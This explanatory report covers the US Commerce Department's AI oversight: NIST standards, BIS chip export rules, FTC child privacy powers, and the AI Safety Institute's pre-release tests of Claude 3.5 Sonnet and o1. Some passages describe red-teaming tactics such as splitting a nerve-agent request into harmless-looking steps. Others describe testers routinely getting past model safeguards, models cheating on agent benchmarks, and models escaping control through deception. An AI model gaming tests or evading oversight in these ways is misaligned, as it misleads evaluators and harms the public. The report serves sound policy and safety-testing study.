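# The US Commerce Department's role in AI oversight: testing frontier models, and the questions of privacy and child safety

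## What the Commerce Department can and cannot do about AI

The US Department of Commerce is the federal department responsible for trade and industry. It lists intellectual property, manufacturing, semiconductors and space commerce among its fields, and since late 2023 it has also housed the federal office that tests advanced AI models. That office opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Since autumn 2026, "super intelligence", or SI, has been the government's official term for artificial intelligence in general, though most writers on AI reserve it for systems that surpass people.

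The center's staff test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and get early access only if the developers agree. Some members of Congress want federal testers to examine how chatbots treat children as well. The law partly determines how much of that the center could do, and the department's legal powers differ greatly from one bureau to the next.

### Standards and advice: NIST and NTIA

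The Commerce Department handles AI testing because it houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. According to *NIST*, a profile by the engineers' association IEEE, its mandate grew at that time from calibration and reference materials to developing technology and passing it on to industry. Testing an AI model is also a measurement problem. Two laboratories that run the same test on the same model should get the same number, and someone has to develop a procedure that ensures they do.

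NIST's AI mandate dates from January 2021 and stands in section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The verbs in it are mild. NIST must "advance" frameworks and guidelines, "support" the development of technical standards, and "participate" in the bodies that write them. It had two years to produce a risk management framework, which had to be voluntary and could not require anyone to use a particular product. The section also lets NIST work on benchmarks and auditing methods, and a 2022 amendment added testbeds, where researchers can study how AI systems fail or come under attack. Congress authorized $64 million for all this in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, with no figure for later years. (An authorization is permission to spend; Congress has to provide the money separately.)

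NIST's mandate also covers privacy. The agency may support voluntary standards for the privacy and security of the datasets that developers use to train AI. Congress also gave it a year to develop best practices for documenting such datasets, including privacy standards for data about people. The section of the law that sets out this mandate does not mention children.

Nothing there allows NIST to license a model, block a release or fine a company that ignores its advice. NIST also cannot demand a copy of a model. It can sign contracts, including cooperative research arrangements, and the center's dealings with developers fit that pattern. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) said its memoranda of understanding with developers provided privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers could try to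 break a model's protections. Developers' terms commonly forbid such attempts, so the government's testers get the company's permission first.

The center itself has little legal basis. The 2021 mandate went to NIST as a whole, before the center existed. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

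Voluntary standards can still gain legal force when states adopt them. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures that point AI developers to NIST's risk framework in their own laws. Texas's 2025 AI statute, for example, lets a company defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI. That legal force comes from the state, and NIST has no say in who enforces it. Some companies also follow NIST's guidance without being required to. Bhavin Shah, the founder of the AI company Moveworks, told a House hearing that NIST's standards were "actually pretty good" and that his firm followed many of the recommendations, according to News From The States.

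The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has even less leverage. It advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy and manages the federal government's use of the radio spectrum. On AI, it mostly writes reports. In July 2024, for instance, it advised against restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and recommended that the government watch for evidence of danger instead. Such reports can influence the president and Congress, but developers don't have to follow them.

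### Export rules that bind

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the branch of the department that can compel compliance. It administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out which American goods, software and technology need an export license. Violators risk prison, fines and the loss of their export privileges, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted when BIS warned companies about using certain Chinese AI chips.

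The bureau's AI controls mainly cover chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, and BIS can change the limits without a new act of Congress. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. In May, BIS also reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever it operates.

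These rules had a large gap until November 2026. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in a country such as Malaysia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling such access.

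The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule regulates the hardware, not the rental contract. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

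"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a cluster. The requirement can also arise after the sale, if an operator takes on Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded qualifying buyers that have an American headquarters or parent.

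All this is binding, unlike anything from NIST, though lawyers may yet dispute its limits. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data center deals "contestable". Commerce had the legal power to issue the rule, but BIS (2026) described it in its own announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

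The same November 2026 rule formally deleted an export category for AI models themselves. The category covered certain model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. BIS had created it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing it. Export law governs who abroad can get American technology, so it does not cover how a chatbot responds to a child in the United States.

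The department both restricts and promotes AI exports. An executive order of July 2025, reproduced by CustomsMobile, directed the Secretary of Commerce to set up a program for selling complete American AI packages abroad, from chips to applications. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new Commerce office as the main national gateway for those exports. The testing center shares this commercial role. Its tasks include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

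### The Federal Trade Commission and children's data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), not the Commerce Department, has most of the power to act against companies that mistreat their users or their users' data. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Both definitions cover AI products, though neither mentions AI. For example, an AI developer deceives its customers if it promises to delete their conversations and then keeps them.

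The FTC also enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The law covers commercial websites and online services aimed at children under 13, and general services whose operators actually know that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These operators must publish what they collect, tell parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting it, and let parents see the data and have it deleted. They must also keep the data secure and hold it only as long as reasonably necessary. When the FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, it said that using a child's data to train AI is not integral to a service, so an operator needs a parent's separate consent to disclose the data to another company for that purpose. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

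COPPA has two important limits for chatbots. It protects only children under 13, and it governs the collection and use of information, not the content of conversations. A chatbot company could comply fully with COPPA and still offer a product that encourages a child to self-harm. The FTC might then try to show that the product was unfair, but that is a different and less settled kind of case.

Still, the FTC can penalize companies and demand information from them, which NIST cannot. In 2022 the FTC accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting children's data through a diet app without proper consent. The settlement included a $1.5 million penalty and required the company to delete the data and destroy any algorithms it had built with them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots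 on minors and what they do with the conversations. (A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant.) However, the FTC does not approve products before they go on sale, and it usually steps in after something has gone wrong. NIST's center can test a model earlier, if the developer agrees.

### What testers can find out

The center focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Its current job is to lead unclassified tests for what NIST calls "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

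The simplest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. A hacking benchmark might consist of a hundred practice computer systems, each with a hidden code, and the score is the share of codes the model finds. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, but a model can sometimes score well without doing the task as intended. The center's research blog has an article on this kind of cheating in tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps).

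Red-teaming is less standardized. Testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for example by posing as a chemistry teacher and asking for a nerve agent recipe in a series of harmless-looking steps. An uplift study measures uplift, or how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same laboratory planning task, let one group use the model and the other only a search engine, and compare how far each gets. Uplift studies come closest to what a security official wants to know, but they need many participants and a lot of time.

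Whatever the method, the right way to set up a test depends on what the tester wants to find out. For example, a tester could ask whether the model behind a homework chatbot for schoolchildren is able to write working malware. This is a question about capability, so the tester wants to see the most the model can do. If possible, its safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop it from giving harmful help) should be off, because a refusal would hide what it can do. The tester could also ask whether the chatbot refuses when a user requests malware, and whether it still refuses on the tenth attempt. This test measures refusals, so the safeguards have to be on. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

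Testing how a chatbot treats a lonely thirteen-year-old resembles a safeguards test but needs a different set-up. The child is not trying to break the safeguards, and problems may build up over weeks of ordinary conversation, so a tester who sends one forbidden request after another would probably miss them.

Prompting a model reveals very little about what the company does with a child's conversations: whether it stores them, who can read them, whether it trains the next model on them and whether it deletes them when a parent asks. Models do sometimes memorize pieces of their training data, so prompting can show that personal data went into a model. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. But such a test cannot show that a company erased a record. To check that, an inspector needs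 the company's databases, access logs and contracts, and either its consent or the legal power to demand them. The memoranda that NIST listed in March 2026 gave its testers access to models and permission to attack them, but the list did not include inspection of user records.

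## 2020 to 2024: Risk guidance from NIST and the Biden executive order

NIST's AI mandate came from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress included in the annual bill that authorizes military spending. President Trump vetoed the bill over provisions unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. In *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, lawyers at Wiley Rein called the result "a massive step forward for American AI policy" well beyond defense.

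NIST's main job under the act was to write the voluntary risk management framework. The U.S. Code requires the framework to include case studies and common definitions for aspects of AI trustworthiness, such as privacy, safety, fairness and bias, and to align with international standards where appropriate. NIST must also update the framework periodically. A president can therefore tell NIST to rewrite it, but dropping it would take an act of Congress.

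### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, a few weeks after the two-year deadline set by Congress. In congressional testimony, NIST described the framework as "non-sector-specific", meaning that a bank and a toy maker use the same text.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) lists seven traits of trustworthy AI. A system should do its job reliably and safely, withstand attacks and failures, and treat people fairly. Users should be able to find out how it reaches its results and who is accountable for them. The system should also be "privacy-enhanced", meaning that its design protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over information about themselves.

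These traits can conflict. If a company deletes every conversation overnight, it better protects a child's privacy but can't check later whether its chatbot told the child something dangerous. NIST acknowledges such trade-offs and leaves the choice to the company.

The practical part of the framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a small company sells schools a homework chatbot for 14-year-olds and rents the underlying model from a large developer.

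Govern covers responsibility at every stage. The company names a person who can take the chatbot offline outside working hours. It writes down what staff should do when a pupil mentions self-harm. Its contract with the developer states whether the developer may train on pupils' messages.

To map the risks, the company works out what it has built and who will use it. It meant to build an algebra tutor, but users can open it on their phones at midnight, and some will talk to it about a breakup. At 14, they are too old to be covered by COPPA, so the company can't assume that complying with that law has dealt with privacy. It also has to account for the second company, whose servers receive every message.

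The company then has to measure the risks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. If pupils have 100,000 conversations a week and the chatbot makes an algebra mistake in one of every 50, it makes about 2,000 mistakes a week. If it also encourages a distressed pupil to hurt themselves in one of every 100,000 conversations, that happens about once a week. Most people would consider the one dangerous reply a greater risk than the 2,000 mistakes.

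A rare dangerous reply is also much harder to find. If the company runs *n* realistic test conversations and sees no dangerous reply, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. It would need 300,000 clean conversations to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. It would do better to test only conversations with distressed pupils. If these make up one in 1,000 conversations and account for all the dangerous replies, an overall rate of one in 100,000 becomes one in 100 among them, and 300 clean conversations are enough to rule out a higher rate. For privacy, the company might count how many stored conversations contain a pupil's full name and check whether deleting an account also removes its backups.

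Under the manage function, the company decides what to do about the results. It might refer distressed pupils to a school counselor, delete logs after 30 days or postpone the launch. NIST asks it to record the decision and the remaining risk, but sets no limit on that risk. The company could record one dangerous reply a week as acceptable and still complete all four functions, and it would not have to show NIST the document.

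### What Biden asked of the department

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department much more work on AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found more than 100 requirements for federal agencies in the order, and many of those on testing and security went to Commerce.

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets deadlines for most of the tasks. NIST had 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to add a companion on generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) to its framework. By the same date, it also had to write guidance on secure software development and red-teaming, and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Biden also asked NIST to help develop screening methods for companies that sell synthetic DNA to use, since AI might help someone design a dangerous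 sequence.

The executive order also assigned work to other parts of the department. NTIA had to report on open-weight models, which it did in July 2024. The Patent and Trademark Office had to explain who counts as the inventor when AI has helped with an invention. The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days to report on ways to label and detect synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that algorithms have generated or heavily altered.

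Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The department proposed a rule for this in January 2024 but did not complete it before he left office.

### The duty to report

Most of this was guidance, but Biden also ordered the department to impose a duty on developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon, and one that escapes human control through deception. A model counted even if it had safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities.

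Developers of such models had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report their red-teaming results. Until NIST had written its red-teaming guidance, these had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order's list did not include the treatment of children or the leaking of personal data.

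Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the order used computing power as a proxy for danger. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

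Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster had a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at 16-bit precision. Running at full speed, a cluster of that capacity would reach the training threshold in 11 to 12 days.

BIS, the department's export control bureau, carried out the duty. It sent a mandatory survey to selected companies on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email BIS each quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that fell below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters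 in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Earlier orders had passed this power to Commerce, and Commerce had passed it to BIS. The bureau argued that makers of aircraft and missile launchers already use AI and will need the strongest models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore has to know who is building these models, whether they work reliably and whether an enemy could sabotage them. BIS added that it must prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use the same models to develop weapons.

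Some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed use of the act, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that supports federal AI testing. The argument for using the act seems reasonable for models that military suppliers might buy. It is weaker for a developer without defense customers, because it then depends almost entirely on what an adversary might do with the model.

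Critics also objected to details of the proposal. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The Institute for Law & AI pointed to the proposal's statement that BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, which it read as giving the bureau extremely broad powers to collect information.

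In principle, BIS might have used that phrase to ask how a model interacts with teenagers, but it would have had to explain how the answer related to national defense. The thresholds would also have excluded many of the relevant products, because a companion chatbot can run on a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Whether the chatbot harms a teenager depends heavily on how its maker designs the product.

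### Privacy in NIST's documents

NIST released the framework's companion, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), in July 2024, on the day of Biden's deadline. The profile covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes these as proposals that organizations choose from according to their own goals and priorities.

Data privacy is one of the 12 risks. NIST suggests, for example, that red-teamers try to make a model reveal personal information or samples of its training data, much as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2. But NIST did not specify the prompts, the number of attempts or the amount of leakage that counts as a failure, so two companies could both follow the advice and get results that aren't comparable.

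Biden's order also asked NIST to help federal agencies evaluate differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about any one person. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes a certain pupil's records and the other does not. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*),

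and the same holds with the datasets swapped. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether the pupil was in the data. With ε = 0.1, including the pupil can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. With ε = 5, it can multiply the probability by 148, which is a very weak promise.

A vendor can also make ε look smaller than it is. If its guarantee covers a single message and a pupil has sent 500, ε for the pupil as a whole can be 500 times larger, which means weaker privacy protection. NIST's SP 800-226 guidelines help agencies notice this sort of problem. They come closer to a test than most of the department's privacy guidance because an evaluator can check a specific mathematical claim. But they apply only where a company makes such a claim, and they don't require chatbot companies to make one.

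### Children in the department's documents

Biden's instructions to the department mentioned children mainly in connection with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The department's report on synthetic content had to cover ways to prevent generative AI from producing CSAM. NIST published the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4), in November 2024.

The report surveys methods developers can use against abuse images. They can remove the images from training data, block requests for them, and scan a model's output before the user sees it. They can also compare images with a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Hashes help to clean training data but are much less useful against new material, because a newly generated image is not on any list.

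AI 100-4 also covers red-teaming but does not set a standard test. Such a test would be unusually hard to write because US law makes it a crime to produce or possess CSAM, with no general exception for safety testers. A tester therefore can't ask a model for such images and count how often it produces them. One indirect method is to check whether a model can produce adult sexual content and, separately, realistic pictures of children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them.

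The Generative AI Profile also covers CSAM, under obscene, degrading and abusive content. NIST warned that training datasets may contain CSAM without the developer's knowledge, and recommended filtering what models produce. Another of the profile's 12 risks, "human-AI configuration", is closer to the worry about companion chatbots. It includes people treating a system as if it were human, relying on it too much or becoming emotionally entangled with it. The department had therefore described the problem by mid-2024, but as a risk for users in general, and it offered advice without a way to score chatbots on that risk.

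The AI Safety Institute wrote a separate guide for developers of the most powerful models. The first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, AI 800-1, appeared in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The institute advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk and make sure it is under control before release. When the department announced the first draft, it said the advice could help prevent harms including child sexual abuse material, biological weapons and cyberattacks. The second draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse.

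AI 800-1 asks for more testing than the other documents, but each developer would still design its own tests and decide what result is good enough. It also deals only with misuse, where somebody wants to cause harm, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to a 14-year-old who confides in it.

NTIA's work on children began before Biden's order and had little to do with AI. In May 2023, the administration set up the Kids Online Health and Safety Task Force, which NTIA, representing the Commerce Department, led with the Department of Health and Human Services. Its July 2024 report was mostly about social media. The task force advised companies to make strong privacy settings the default for young users, design for their age, and cut back features that encourage excessive use. It also urged Congress to pass laws on young people's privacy and safety online.

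The task force's advice could apply to a companion chatbot that tries to keep a teenager talking. In some ways it suits that case better than NIST's guidance does, because the task force started from how children use a product. But the report, like NIST's guidance, was voluntary, and it did not include a procedure for measuring whether a feature encourages excessive use.

### After the revocation

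President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and signed a new AI order three days later, according to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025). The new order (Federal Register, 2025) required White House advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance".

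The main loss was the reporting duty. BIS had not finalized its rule, so developers were not yet under a permanent obligation, but the government lost its plan to make them hand over test results every quarter. The AI Safety Institute remained in place at first because the department had created it under older powers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that January. The group also expected finished documents such as the Generative AI Profile to stay in place unless the new administration had specific objections.

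In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. Privacy was not on that list. By August 2026, the web edition of the framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), carried a notice that a revision was in progress, but the 2023 text was still the current version. The revision may also reach the Generative AI Profile, because the profile's 12 risks include environmental impacts, harmful bias and "information integrity", which covers misinformation.

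For now, the profile has the clearest legal effect of any of these documents, because companies can cite it in their defense under Texas's AI statute, which took effect in January 2026. AI 100-4 is also a finished report, and Trump's revocation of the Biden order did not by itself withdraw it. AI 800-1 was still a draft when Biden left office. The guidelines on differential privacy, which the order had called for, were also unfinished, but NIST published the final version in March 2025, about six weeks after the revocation. The task force's report was never binding and did not depend on the order.

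The most recent change is in terminology. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence" left the existing legal definitions of AI unchanged for now. That November, NIST (2026) issued a draft on attacks against machine learning systems as an "SI Report".

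## November 2023 to January 2025: The AI Safety Institute and its first model tests

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after the president signed Executive Order 14110. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain for the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and the British government had just announced its own institute. According to the Department of Commerce (2023), the US institute would develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide researchers with environments for testing models.

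The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST to do work that Biden's order had assigned to the department. The order did not mention the institute, and Congress passed no law to create it. Creating it this way was quick, but it meant that a later secretary could rename the institute or change its mission without asking Congress.

The testing plan built on voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who advised the institute, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the institute's main aim was to design and run the tests in those commitments.

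### Staff, money and the consortium

Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, after working on Biden's order at the White House's National Economic Council. Elham Tabassi, who had worked on emerging technologies at NIST, ran the technical programs as chief technology officer, according to TIME. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, became head of AI safety. In that method, people compare a model's answers and the developer uses their preferences to train the model. Kelly stepped down in February 2025, Digital Watch reported in *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*.

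The institute was small. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024. The British institute had about £50 million a year (roughly $65 million) and dozens of technical staff, according to the moderator of an interview with Kelly at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In that interview, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Kelly described the institute as a startup inside the government and said she was recruiting researchers from MIT and Stanford.

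Kelly divided the work into testing, guidance and research. She acknowledged that few government bodies do all three, but argued that nobody yet knew why models produce some of their outputs or which safeguards work best. In her view, testers therefore needed to work alongside researchers, and both had to help write guidance such as AI 800-1, the draft on misuse.

In February 2024, the department also launched a consortium to advise the institute. It had more than 200 members at first and about 280 by that summer, including the leading AI developers, universities, nonprofits, and companies in fields such as health care and finance. In July, the institute set up task forces of members on biosecurity, safeguards, and getting organizations to use NIST's risk framework and its Generative AI Profile. Kelly wanted the members to improve the institute's tests as well as its guidance. This meant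 developers could help shape tests that the institute might later run on their own models.

### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.

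The institute planned to work with the British institute to advise the companies on making their models safer. It could also offer them expertise that a private company would struggle to hire. Kelly mentioned the defense and intelligence agencies' knowledge of cyberattacks, and the specialists on biological risks in the departments of energy, homeland security and health.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. As part of NIST, the institute could not demand a model, block a release, or order a company to fix a weakness. NIST's announcement did not define a "major" model or set a minimum number of days for testing.

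A month earlier, Kelly had said that all the leading frontier developers had committed to working with the institute on tests, but only these two signed agreements in 2024. The institute could choose models below the computing threshold in Biden's reporting rule. Kelly said it would look for large jumps in capability, because some smaller models were beating larger ones on scientific benchmarks. One of her examples was Anthropic's Sonnet, and the institute's first published test was of an upgraded Sonnet.

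### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. The American and British institutes had tested it beforehand and shared their first findings with the company, but they did not publish them until November 19. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The model is now long out of date, so its scores are mainly useful as a record of how the institutes worked.

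The testers compared it with three models already available to the public: the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a new model is no better at hacking than the ones already on the market, its release adds less risk.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with its next action, such as a command to run. The software carried out the command in an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the tests, staff practiced on a separate set of tasks and corrected prompts or tools that were limiting the model's performance.

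To test hacking ability, the American institute used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the model has to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". The institute gave the model ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score, called Pass@10, was the share of challenges the model solved at least once. This can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try has a chance of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of solving it at least once in ten tries. The testers considered Pass@10 realistic where a user can easily check whether an attempt has worked and try again.

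The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. The testers' formula gives a standard error of about 7.4 percentage points for Sonnet's score, so this difference means very little. None of the models solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, and the hardest challenge had taken almost 25 hours.

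The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately so that the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. Experts graded them by the skill they required. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of those suited to a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer without security training, while the older Sonnet solved 82%. On challenges for an "apprentice" with one to three years of experience in security, the upgraded model solved 36% and the older one 29%. There were only 14 of these, so that gap was also a single challenge. All the models failed the three hardest challenges.

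British testers also gave the model hints on tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one task, it found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the critical one even with extra guidance. In another, a tester supplied the right strategy and part of the code, but the model still did not produce a working attack.

The biology test used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark about practical laboratory research. The American institute asked the model to interpret DNA and protein sequences, plan molecular cloning, find faults in laboratory protocols, and read figures and tables from research papers. For the sequence and cloning questions, it gave the model bioinformatics software, since the human experts had also been able to use tools.

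With these tools, the model did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and clearly worse on the other three sets. These results provide little evidence about weapons, because the testers did not ask about biological weapons. They wrote that laboratory uplift studies would give a better idea of the real effect. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

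To measure AI development skills, the American institute asked the model to improve small machine learning programs, including one that identifies marine animals in underwater photographs. It put the results on a common scale:

normalized score = (model's result − baseline) / (best human result − baseline).

A score of 57% would mean raising the share of animals identified from 40% to about 63%, if the best human version identified 80%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% over nine tasks and the best comparison model 48%. The testers did not find the improvement over the older Sonnet statistically significant. In the British tests, the new model scored about the same as the older one on software engineering (66% against 64%) and well above the best comparison model on general reasoning (47% against 35%).

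The safeguards test had the clearest result. Both institutes used known methods of getting around refusals to send the model requests it would normally refuse. The American testers got answers that the safeguards should have blocked in most cases, and the British testers routinely got past the safeguards. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses at the time. The institutes noted that a developer can also prevent misuse by means outside the model, which they had not tested.

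### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on December 5, 2024, and the institutes published their report on it on December 18. This time US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered only biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and left out safeguards. They compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The testers had an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. It also made mistakes when calling tools and formatting answers. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher.

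Because the upgraded Sonnet was one of the comparison models, the two reports give two sets of scores for it, a few weeks apart:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet, November report | Upgraded Sonnet, December report | o1, December report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |
| Non-expert hacking challenges (UK) | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Apprentice hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 46% | 36% |
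| Improving machine learning programs (US) | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 67% | 50% |

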